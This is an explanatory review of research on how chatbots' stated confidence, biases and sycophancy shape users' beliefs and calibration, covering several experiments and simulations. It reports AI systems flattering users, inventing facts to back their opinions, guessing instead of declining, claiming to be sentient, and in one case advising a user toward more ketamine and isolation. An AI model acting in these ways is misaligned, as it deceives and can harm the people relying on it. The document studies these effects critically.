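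Users who see months of posts from people who agree with them may become surer of their opinions without changing them. A survey that asks only for opinions would not detect this, so the Facebook and YouTube experiments that found no effect could have missed such a change. That is no reason to think one occurred, since a feed full of disagreement might equally make people less sure.

Most of the questions also had no correct answer, so even a confidence rating would not have shown whether people were overconfident. The news quiz did have correct answers, and it offered "unsure" as a third option, which is a crude measure of confidence, but Stray and colleagues report the quiz as a single knowledge score. If they had asked how sure people were of each headline, the final survey alone could have supplied more than 18,000 answers for comparing confidence with accuracy across six feeds.

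## How an AI system's confidence and bias pass to its users

The experiments on feeds rarely measured how sure people were, but confidence was central to a hypothesis about chatbots that Celeste Kidd and Abeba Birhane published in *Science* in June 2023. Kidd, one of the psychologists behind the daxxy experiments, and Birhane, an AI researcher, argued that people learn more readily from sources that seem confident and knowledgeable, and are slow to revise a belief once they hold it with high confidence. A chatbot answers fluently just when its user is unsure and most open to persuasion, so the user may quickly adopt a wrong answer and keep believing it.

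Kidd and Birhane base parts of their argument on earlier psychology research. They cite a 2001 study in which children learned better from someone who claimed to know the subject, and a 2022 study in which repetition strengthened people's belief in false statements, even ones that contradicted what they already knew. They also cite the daxxy experiments for the claim that people weigh evidence differently once they have an answer, but those experiments did not test that claim.

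Kidd and Birhane were conjecturing when they extended their argument from people to chatbots. Their article reported no experiment with an AI system, although Trinity College Dublin (2023) announced its conclusions as "new findings". They expected chatbots to distort beliefs more than human speakers do. People signal doubt with pauses, corrections and phrases like "I think", but Kidd and Birhane wrote that generative models had no representation of uncertainty and no way to indicate this lack to users. They also expected users to believe a chatbot faster if they see it as a thinking being. They called for research to measure such effects, and later experiments have tested several of these ideas.

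### An AI that was 80% sure

In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined whether people's confidence in their own answers moves towards the confidence an AI states. They asked 270 people in the United States to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours. Participants answered on a slider that also recorded how sure they were, from 51% to 100%. They answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI was right on 32 of its 40 questions and stated an average confidence of 80.4%, so there was almost no gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

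Half of the participants learned after every question whether they had been right. The AI advised some participants, worked as an equal partner with others, and made the decisions for the rest while they watched, but its role made no measurable difference. In all three roles, participants answered and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer and confidence, so the AI could affect those ratings only on later questions.

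Participants' average confidence moved closer to 80.4% after the AI was introduced. The table shows how much the gap shrank relative to the first 40 questions, in standard deviations.

| | With the AI | Alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| No outcome feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Outcome feedback after each question | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Among people who received no feedback, the shift persisted after the AI's advice ended. With feedback, the shift was smaller, and what remained afterwards was too small to distinguish from zero. None of these shifts was large. Among participants whom the AI advised, the distance had a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points. If the spread was similar elsewhere, a shift of 0.42 standard deviations is about two points.

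It is also uncertain whether the AI's confidence caused the shift. The experiment had no control group without an AI, and every participant saw the same AI. Most participants were less confident than the AI, so anything that raised their confidence, including practice, would have brought them closer to its 80.4%. Li and colleagues reply that accuracy did not improve and that some people who had been surer than the AI became less sure. But practice can raise confidence without raising accuracy, and people who give unusually high ratings tend to give lower ones the next time anyway. Feedback would also have limited any rise due to practice, since participants working alone were right only 64% of the time. A stronger test would show everyone the same AI answers, with a stated confidence of about 65% for a random half and 95% for the rest.

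The participants who received AI advice could revise their answer after seeing the AI's prediction. Their confidence differed from the AI's by an average of 7.9 points for their first answer and 3.0 points for their final one. This shift is fairly sensible, because someone who accepts an answer from an AI that is right 80% of the time should be about 80% sure of it. Some of the shift may also come from the AI's agreement with the participant, regardless of its stated confidence.

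It is less sensible for people to carry that confidence over to answers they give without the AI. During the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI. Suppose one of them is right 64% of the time and her confidence rises from 74% to 77%. Her confidence is now closer to the AI's, but she is overconfident by 13 points instead of 10. A well-calibrated AI can therefore leave its users worse calibrated if it is better at the task than they are. For the 25 participants who were overconfident and more confident than the AI, moving toward the AI's confidence would have improved their calibration.

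Poor calibration can also make joint decisions worse. When the AI was a partner, the computer chose whichever answer came with higher confidence, so a person's inflated 85% would override the AI's well-calibrated 80%. Participants with worse calibration tended to get worse joint results (correlation −0.43).

### Judging one's own work after getting help

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, calls the transfer of confidence "a robust mechanism". That is too strong, because the study by Li and colleagues lacked a control group. The review's main evidence is two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in which 246 and 452 people solved logic problems like those in the US law school admission test. In the first, people with a chatbot scored about 3 points above a reference level for the test but overestimated their own scores by about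 4 points.

Without a chatbot's help, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most, which is known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. This effect weakened or disappeared among people using the chatbot. Koch suggests that people judge themselves by the quality of what they produce, and a chatbot makes nearly everyone's work look good. Another possible explanation is that getting help from the same chatbot makes people's scores more alike, and the smaller gap between weak and strong performers makes any pattern harder to see.

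These results show that people can do better with AI and still misjudge how well they did. Koch gives no comparable figure for people working alone, so it is unclear whether AI made the misjudgement worse.

Koch describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students, some of whom practised with a tutor based on GPT-4. The basic version raised practice results by 48%, but students who had used it did 17% worse than the control group on a later test without the tutor. A student who judged her ability by her practice results would have been overconfident going into that test. A version designed to protect learning avoided much of the drop in test results.

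AI can also help people judge their own abilities. Koch describes a 2025 study by von Zahn and colleagues in which people became better at this, and at deciding what to delegate, when explanations made clear how the AI's reasoning differed from theirs.

### What a chatbot's explanation leaves out

Users need to judge a chatbot's accuracy as well as their own. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read a chatbot's explanation of its answer and then estimate the chance that the answer was right.

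Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with probabilities that users normally don't see. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, including the letters A to D in a multiple-choice question. For GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, the researchers used the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. For GPT-4o mini, which answered trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

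One measure of how well such numbers separate right answers from wrong ones is how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher number than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance alone would give 50%. The right answer had the higher number 75% to 78% of the time using the models' probabilities, but only 59% to 60% using participants' estimates. The models' probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers to trust, but the models' explanations conveyed little of it. Kidd and Birhane were right that users were not getting a representation of uncertainty, but wrong that generative models had none.

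Participants also trusted the multiple-choice answers too much. With GPT-3.5, their estimates missed the actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. Gigerenzer's objection to quiz questions applies here, because the questions were not a representative sample. The researchers chose them to cover the whole range of the model's confidence, so GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of them correctly. But the objection does not explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since that ability does not depend on how much they trusted the chatbot overall.

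A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each one expressed the model's certainty as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and was either long, short or a bare statement of the answer and its certainty. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and about nine words. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People did so 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement, a difference that could be chance. The certainty wording had a strong effect, and people trusted an answer less when it was marked "not sure".

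If people understand such wording, a chatbot could help them by matching it to the probability the model assigns to its answer. UC Irvine (2025), the lead researcher's university, announced that chatbots can be trained to do this, but the study only simulated it. Steyvers and colleagues selected the estimates they had already collected where the wording happened to match the model's probability. In that subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

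However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. They chose its answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps most when a person can look up the right one.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have caused the problem, since people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. Another possibility is that once a model has stated an answer, it tends to continue with text that supports that answer. The study tested neither idea.

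### How often newer models guess

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are long out of date, and newer models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of this with 3,000 questions. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all.

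In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lowest rate in late 2026 is 4%, for both Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

A model with a low hallucination rate can still give unreliable answers. Ignoring partial answers, if a model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly, answers half of the other 21 wrongly and declines the rest, about 12% of the answers it gives are wrong. A model that answers only 20 correctly, answers 8% of the other 80 wrongly and declines the rest has a much lower hallucination rate, but about 24% of its answers are wrong. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, so users also need to know how many questions it answers correctly.

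Developers have had a reason to let models guess. As Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out, guessing can only raise the score on a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers. Like the Brier score, the firm's own net score penalizes bluffing. It subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a guess with probability *p* of being right adds 2*p* − 1 points on average, which is a gain only when *p* is above 50%.

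These tests do not involve users, so they cannot show how a reply of "I don't know" affects people's confidence. But such a reply at least gives the user a reason to look elsewhere.

### How a small bias grew

An AI can also pass on a systematic error in its answers. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed a small bias from one group of people to an AI and on to another group:

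1. Fifty people each saw 100 sets of twelve faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time.
2. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. The network classified 65.3% of new sets as more sad.
3. Fifty new people first did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more sets. Each time they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, rising from 50.7% in the first 50 trials to 61.4% in the last 50.

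The third group's figures count only the answers people gave before seeing the network's answer to the same set, so these people had learned to lean towards "more sad" and were not copying the network.

The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it called every set of faces more sad. The faces were no help in predicting random answers, so the network could do no better than always choosing "more sad", which was right 53% of the time. People's real answers were 63% accurate, and training on them gave a result between these extremes. If the network had reported a 53% chance of "more sad" instead of choosing the more likely answer, it would have kept the bias at its original size. Amplification therefore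 depends partly on how developers turn a network's predictions into answers.

Other people did not amplify the bias. Instead of training a network on the original answers, Glickman and Sharot showed them to another group of people, who then answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, about as often as the first group. When new participants worked with that second group's answers, their own rate of "more sad" answers barely changed, from 50.6% to 51.5%.

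The human partners gave less biased answers than the network, and participants may also have trusted them less. To separate these two effects, the researchers told some participants that the network's answers came from a person and others that people's answers came from an AI. The table shows the average rise in "more sad" answers, in percentage points.

| Source of the answers | Participants thought it was an AI | Participants thought it was a person |
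|---|---|---|
| The network | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| People | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The network's answers and the "AI" label both added to the bias that participants learned over time. The label had a larger effect on whether people gave way in a disagreement. They changed their answer about a third of the time when they thought they were dealing with an AI, whether the other answer really came from the network or from a person. When they thought they were dealing with a person, they changed it 17% of the time for the network's answers and 11% for people's. This supports Kidd and Birhane's expectation that people would be quicker to believe an AI, at least on this task. Doing so could be rational, since people may have good reason to think a computer is better at averaging faces.

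Glickman and Sharot describe a feedback loop, but their experiment covered only one cycle of it. They did not train a second network on the third group's answers, so the study does not show whether the bias would keep growing.

An accurate AI can make people more accurate in the same way. In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, then saw a program's estimate. One program was always correct, and its users' average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Another program's estimates were about 25 points too high on average, and its users' average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. In longer versions with 50 people each, the correct program improved users' accuracy by 3.6 points, and the biased one increased their bias by 5.0 points.

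The correct program's estimates were effectively outcome feedback. The biased program's estimates appeared on the screen in the same way, and participants had nothing to check them against. Participants believed that the correct program had influenced them more, but the measured influence of the two was about equal.

Finally, Glickman and Sharot tested a widely used image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing such pictures. They chose white men 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% after. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figures were 28.4% and 27.3%. The pictures affected the choices, but participants knew the pictures showed financial managers and answered the same question again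 soon afterwards, so some may have been matching the pictures without changing their view of who works in finance.

Glickman and Sharot call for further research on how long such effects last. Li and colleagues' participants kept some of their added confidence after the AI was removed, but the whole experiment lasted about half an hour. Neither team tested Kidd and Birhane's most worrying claim, that false beliefs acquired from a chatbot are hard to correct. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning people to get the same false statement from a chatbot or a plain page, correcting the statement a week later, and comparing how many in each group still believe it.

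## A number-rule experiment with chatbots

The AI systems in those experiments generated their own answers, which people could adopt. A chatbot can also start from the user's answer and supply evidence for it. In early 2026, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths worked out mathematically how such evidence should affect a person's beliefs, then tested the prediction with a number puzzle from 1960.

### The 2-4-6 task

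Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To find the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each one fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt "highly confident". The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Twenty-two students first announced a wrong rule, most often "increasing by two", after trying fewer than four sets on average. The six who got it right at the first announcement had tried eight.

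A student who thinks the rule is "increasing by two" tends to try triples such as 6-8-10 and 20-22-24. These all fit Wason's rule too, so she hears "yes" every time and becomes more confident. Only a triple that breaks her rule but fits his, such as 2-4-7, can expose the mistake. Even after being told that their rule was wrong, students next tried a triple that still fitted it in just over half of cases.

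Wason thought his students were failing to look for evidence against their ideas. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) instead described them as using a positive test strategy, which means testing cases they expected to fit their guess. They showed that the strategy's value depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. Every sequence that increases by two also fits Wason's rule, "increasing", so positive tests can never refute the guess "increasing by two". But if the true rule were "three even numbers", a student with the same guess who tried 1-3-5 would hear "no" and learn that her guess was wrong. Wason had designed his puzzle so that the strategy would fail, and Klayman and Ha argued that it often works well elsewhere.

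In one experiment, people did much better at Wason's puzzle when the experimenter called the two kinds of triple "DAX" and "MED" instead of right and wrong. They still used positive tests, but now they had two rules to test.

### Examples chosen to fit a guess

In Batista and Griffiths's theory, a user forms a guess from a little evidence and tells the chatbot, which replies with an example of the kind that would turn up if the guess were true. The user mistakes this example, which was based on her guess, for a fair sample of the world. She then correctly updates her belief by Bayes' rule, as the ideal learner in the daxxy experiments did.

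Suppose a narrow rule fits 10 triples and a broad rule fits 100, including those 10. A user thinks the odds are 9 to 1 against the narrow rule but mentions it to the chatbot, which shows her a triple that fits the narrow rule. Each of those 10 triples has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing if the narrow rule is true and a 1 in 100 chance if the broad rule is. Each fitting triple therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the narrow rule by ten.

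| Fitting triples seen | Odds, narrow to broad | Belief in the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 10 to 9 | 53% |
| 2 | 100 to 9 | 92% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 9 | 99% |

If the broad rule is true, three examples have made her almost certain of something false. A single triple drawn at random from the broad rule would have had a 90% chance of ruling out the narrow rule.

If she had known that the chatbot was picking only from the 10 triples that fitted her guess, she would have stayed at 10%, because she would have expected such a triple under either rule. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) lists several assumptions that learners can make about how examples were chosen, such as by a teacher to help or by an advocate to persuade. People may be bad at choosing the right assumption. *Data in context* (2021) cites work by the psychologist Klaus Fiedler for the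 view that people draw inferences from a sample quite well but are bad at judging whether it is representative.

Batista and Griffiths also found that users' average belief in the narrow rule does not change. Suppose 1,000 users all start with 10% belief in that rule, and 100 guess it while 900 guess the broad rule. The chatbot shows each user one triple drawn from the rule they guessed. Belief in the narrow rule rises to 53% for all 100 users who guessed it. Of the other 900, 90 happen to see a triple that fits the narrow rule, and their belief also rises to 53%, while belief among the remaining 810 drops to zero. The average is still 10%. After three triples, about 101 users are 99% sure of the narrow rule, the other 899 have ruled it out, and the average is still 10%.

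The general result is short enough to write down:

Σ P(example) × P(rule | example) = P(rule), summed over all possible examples

It holds because the chatbot's examples, pooled over all users, appear exactly as often as the users expected. The calculation doesn't depend on which rule is true. A survey that recorded only average belief would show no change in these 1,000 people, although almost all of them had become nearly or completely certain.

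The result requires users to name each rule with a probability equal to their belief in it. If all 1,000 named the broad rule because it seemed more likely, average belief in the narrow one would fall to about 5% after one triple, whichever rule was true.

### Five versions of a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online and made the rule "three even numbers". In each of three rounds, participants saw a triple, stated a rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the other two triples, and its instructions were different for each of five groups.

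| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| None about which numbers to choose (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Choose numbers that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Validate the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% | shown only in a chart |
| Choose numbers that break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
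| Show random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

The clearest finding is the difference between the default chatbot and the random numbers. People who saw random even numbers found the rule five times as often, and the 95% interval for the difference, 13 to 34 percentage points, is well clear of zero. The default chatbot had much the same results as the one told to confirm people's guesses, although nobody had told it to confirm anything. (Training on users' approval is one possible reason.)

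Klayman and Ha had used this rule, "three even numbers", as an example where positive tests can work. A participant who believed the rule was "increasing by two" could have discovered her mistake by trying 1-3-5, which fits her rule but not the true one. But the chatbot chose the numbers, and when told to confirm her guess, it picked only positive tests that fit both rules, such as 8-10-12.

Other parts of the theory had less support. It predicted that people would find the rule more often when the chatbot tried to disprove their guesses than when it confirmed them, but the difference of 5.7 points could easily be chance (*p* = 0.14). The numbers chosen to disprove a guess may have ruled out too few wrong rules. The triple 2-8-14 refutes "increasing by two" but fits "increasing by equal steps", so a participant could move from one wrong rule to the next. Random even numbers tend to rule out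 several patterns at once. If that is why they helped, the variety of the numbers mattered more than whether they contradicted the participant's current guess.

Flattery alone also does not seem to have been the problem. More people discovered the rule with the chatbot that enthusiastically validated them than with the default one, though the counts were only about a dozen and half a dozen, out of roughly 100 people in each group.

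More people dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If the people who left were the ones who were stuck, the random group's success rate is too high. But even if a sixth of the group had left and none of them would have found the rule, its success rate would still be about 25%, four times the figure for the default chatbot, so dropout can't explain the main result.

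It is less clear how far the result applies to ordinary chatbot use. The typical participant spent five and a half minutes on a puzzle, with no prior opinion about it and nothing at stake. No group worked without a chatbot, so the experiment does not show that people do worse with one than they would by testing their own guesses. Wason's students, who tested their own, also did poorly. And an ordinary chatbot does not always make people more confident. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an ordinary chatbot lowered people's confidence in their first leaning, while a sycophantic version raised it.

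### Whether the lower confidence was better calibrated

The random group's 56.8-point fall in confidence is an improvement only if people had been too confident. Batista and Griffiths report the change in confidence but not the starting level. Average confidence must have started between 56.8% and 100%, so it ended between 0% and 43%. Since 29.5% of the group were right, their final confidence gap was between −30 and +14 points.

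The default group should have started at about the same level, because everyone had seen the same three numbers. It would then have finished at least 62% sure with 5.9% right, making it overconfident by at least 56 percentage points. The two averages leave out slightly different people, but the difference is large enough that some error wouldn't change the conclusion. On average, people who got random numbers ended with far more realistic confidence.

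In the group whose guesses the chatbot disproved, confidence fell by 20.6 points overall but by only 15.8 among those who never found the rule. Those who found it must have lost more, around 50 points if the two figures cover the same participants. A larger drop makes sense for them, because they had to give up a first guess they had felt sure of and ended with a new one they had barely tested. But since confidence fell most among the people who were right, the whole group's calibration may have got worse by Baer and Kidd's stricter definition, even as its average overconfidence shrank. Batista and Griffiths do not give the same breakdown for the random group.

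### A simulated conversation that tips

The number puzzle lasted three rounds, but some people talk to chatbots for months, and a few become very confident in bizarre beliefs. Researchers call this delusional spiraling. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) begins with Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. Within weeks of starting to talk with a chatbot, he believed he was living in a false universe, and on its advice he took more ketamine and cut off his family. The Human Line Project, a support group, documented almost 300 such cases.

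Chandra and colleagues wanted to know whether sycophancy could do this to someone who reasons perfectly. They simulated conversations about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. The user starts out 50% sure of each, and every round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
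2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true answer.
3. If the chatbot is being impartial, it picks one of the facts at random and reports it truthfully. If it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes something up if it has to.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

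The chance that a given reply is sycophantic is π. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for leading models in 2025. For each of eleven values of π, they ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted the conversations in which the user ever became 99% sure of the false answer, an outcome they call a catastrophic spiral.

Each report multiplies the user's odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other. She becomes 99% sure of the false answer once misleading reports outnumber helpful ones by twelve. With an impartial chatbot, this happens in less than 1% of conversations. Sycophancy changes the balance of the reports she gets:

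share of reports that favour the truth = (1 − π) × 0.6 + π × her belief in the truth

With π at 0.5 and the user undecided, 55% of reports favour the truth. If bad luck lowers her belief in the truth to 20%, the share falls to 40%, and the conversation then tends to push her further from the truth. The tipping point is a belief of 40%, which she can reach after a single misleading report at the start. This can happen without the chatbot planning to persuade her, because it agrees with what she said last and its reply influences what she says next.

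In the simulations, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common with π at 0.1 than with an impartial chatbot. With π at 1, when every reply was sycophantic, they occurred in half of conversations. To check that agreement was responsible and not just false information, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made things up at random. It also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every level of π above zero.

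### True facts and informed users

Chandra and colleagues tested the obvious remedy of stopping the chatbot from making things up. They simulated a "factual" sycophant, which reports only true facts but chooses the one that suits the user best. Spirals became less common but still increased with π. Both of the chatbot's facts favour the truth in only 36% of rounds, and in the rest at least one favours the false answer. A chatbot that always flatters a user convinced of that answer will therefore support it in 64% of rounds, although only 40% of the facts favour it.

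Another remedy is to tell users about sycophancy. The informed user in the model knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it is sycophantic (π), which she estimates during the conversation. If the chatbot supports whatever she says, she learns to discount it, and her belief stays near 50%.

Informing users worked much better than the paper's abstract might suggest. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* points out that the chart of spiral rates runs up to 60% for naive users but only to 1.5% for informed ones. The rate for informed users was still significantly above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5, but it declined from 0.6 upwards because constant flattery is easy to spot. With a factual sycophant, their rate was above the baseline from 0.2 upwards, and the factual chatbot did more harm than the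 one that invented things. Chandra and colleagues suspect that carefully chosen truths leave fewer statistical traces than inventions do.

Some spirals are unavoidable even for a perfectly calibrated person, who should be wrong about one time in a hundred when she is 99% sure. If she starts at 50% and understands her source correctly, the chance that she will ever become 99% sure of the false answer is at most 1 in 99. For the informed user, this limit applies to the average over all the values of π she considered possible, so the rate can be higher at some of them. Rates of around 1% are therefore compatible with good calibration. The increases over the baseline are real within the model, but with 10,000 conversations at each setting, even a difference of a fraction of a percentage point can be statistically significant.

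The alarming rates are for the naive user, and calling her ideal is generous. She is modeled as completely certain that the chatbot is impartial, and this false belief makes her vulnerable because she cannot revise it, even if the chatbot agrees with her a hundred times in a row. A Bayesian who allowed for even a small chance of flattery could have noticed the pattern.

### From the ideal reasoner to real people

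Real people could be more robust than the ideal user simulated by Chandra and colleagues, who describe her as an upper bound. Her spiraling therefore doesn't quite support their argument that it should be no surprise when humans spiral. Someone who ignores the chatbot will never spiral, though she also learns nothing from it. People can also be slow to change their minds, start with strong opinions, or ask someone else, and any of these might protect them better than the simulated user's flawless reasoning from a single source.

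The model shows that a person can reason soundly and still end up badly wrong, which counts against blaming the victims for being gullible. It cannot show how common such spirals are, since Chandra and colleagues chose the settings arbitrarily and report that a higher starting belief in the truth makes spirals rarer. It also cannot show that this is what happened to Torres. The simulations contradict United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, which describes the spiral as "structurally guaranteed" whatever the user's initial scepticism. Spirals did not always occur in the simulations, and their frequency depended on the user's starting belief.

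A warning may do less for real people than it did for the informed user. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less than people who saw no banner, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but were about as convinced that they had been in the right and about as willing to make amends.

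The title overstates this a little. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter. They estimated that the two sycophancy warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, but the intervals reached 0.19 and 0.20, so an effect of 0.15 remains possible. They also had no group with an ordinary chatbot for comparison, so it is unclear how much influence there was for the warnings to remove.

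Warnings may work better against a chatbot that argues with its user. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning gave some protection to participants who read it before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their views. People probably find it easier to be suspicious of someone who wants to change their mind than of someone who agrees with them.

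The closest evidence on actual delusions comes from chat logs. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely and this effect fades over the following turns. The statistical model fitted significantly better when the chatbot's messages could influence the user's than when influence ran only from user to chatbot.

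The strongest influence, however, was the chatbot's own earlier messages, which the simulated conversations leave out. On average, a chatbot's earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion, and raised the odds for the user's next message by about half. Users strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but this effect faded almost at once. The simulated sycophant responds only to the user's latest opinion, so it would change its view if the user did, whereas the real chatbots seem to have carried on with what they had already said.

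The conversations also differed in subject from a question about vaccines. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a companion analysis, found that chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Outside facts are not much help to a user in deciding whether her chatbot is conscious when it keeps telling her that it is.

Mehta and colleagues could not determine from the logs what caused the delusions. An experiment would have been unethical, so they relied on the order of the messages, and the same order might appear if a person's illness was getting worse for other reasons. Many of the 19 users came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the sample would miss anyone whose chatbot had talked them out of a strange idea. The labels were also rough. About a third of the user messages that the language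 model marked as delusional did not look delusional to most of the human raters who checked them.

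## Experiments on chatbot advice that reached different results

Three teams have run experiments on how agreeable chatbots affect people more generally, which chat logs from 19 people who had delusions can't show. The experiments had about 7,200 participants in total. Two teams found that sycophantic chatbots made people more convinced that they were right. The third found that an ordinary chatbot, which was also sycophantic, brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

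### Advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 models 11,587 messages of three kinds: requests for everyday advice, statements about harmful or dishonest acts, and posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Another language model judged whether each reply approved of what the user had done or planned to do. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

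This figure seems to mean percentage points. On everyday advice, people approved of 39% of actions, and the models' rate was "48%" higher. On the Reddit posts, the models approved in 51% of cases and people in none, because the researchers had selected posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. No rate can be 51% higher than zero in relative terms, so at least that figure is a difference in points. The rates also exclude replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, which left the median model with only 885 counted replies to the 3,027 everyday questions.

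In the first two of three experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum. Each read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Everyone then rated on a seven-point scale how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends. The table shows how ratings differed between people who got approval and people who did not.

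| | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they felt | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The first experiment also varied the tone of the replies, but a warm tone did not clearly change these effects. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Participants trusted the reply more when they believed this, but approval influenced them about as much when they thought an AI had written it.

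The percentages imply that people rated themselves between about 5.1 and 5.3 on average after approval in all three experiments, and about 3.3, 3.6 and 4.2 after disapproval. The effect therefore varied mainly because the ratings after disapproval differed between experiments. Every group received advice, so the experiments can't show how much approval raised people's ratings and how much disapproval lowered them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

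For the imagined quarrels, the forum's verdict provides a rough standard of accuracy, and the chatbot's approval moved people away from that verdict. The real quarrels had no such standard. Some of those participants may have been in the right, and a chatbot that disapproved of them would have made their judgement worse.

### The choice of human baseline

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University responded to this work in a letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (*Science*, July 2026). Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect but questions the comparison with people. Highly rated online comments, Meng objects, may not reflect how people respond to each other in real life, where they flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

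Cheng and colleagues answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right baseline depends on the role a chatbot plays. Users treat the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, so any single baseline is imperfect. The researchers had used people with no stake in the quarrel as their baseline because users often see AI as neutral. Judgements from paid online workers gave similar results, but the researchers left open how a chatbot would compare with a close friend.

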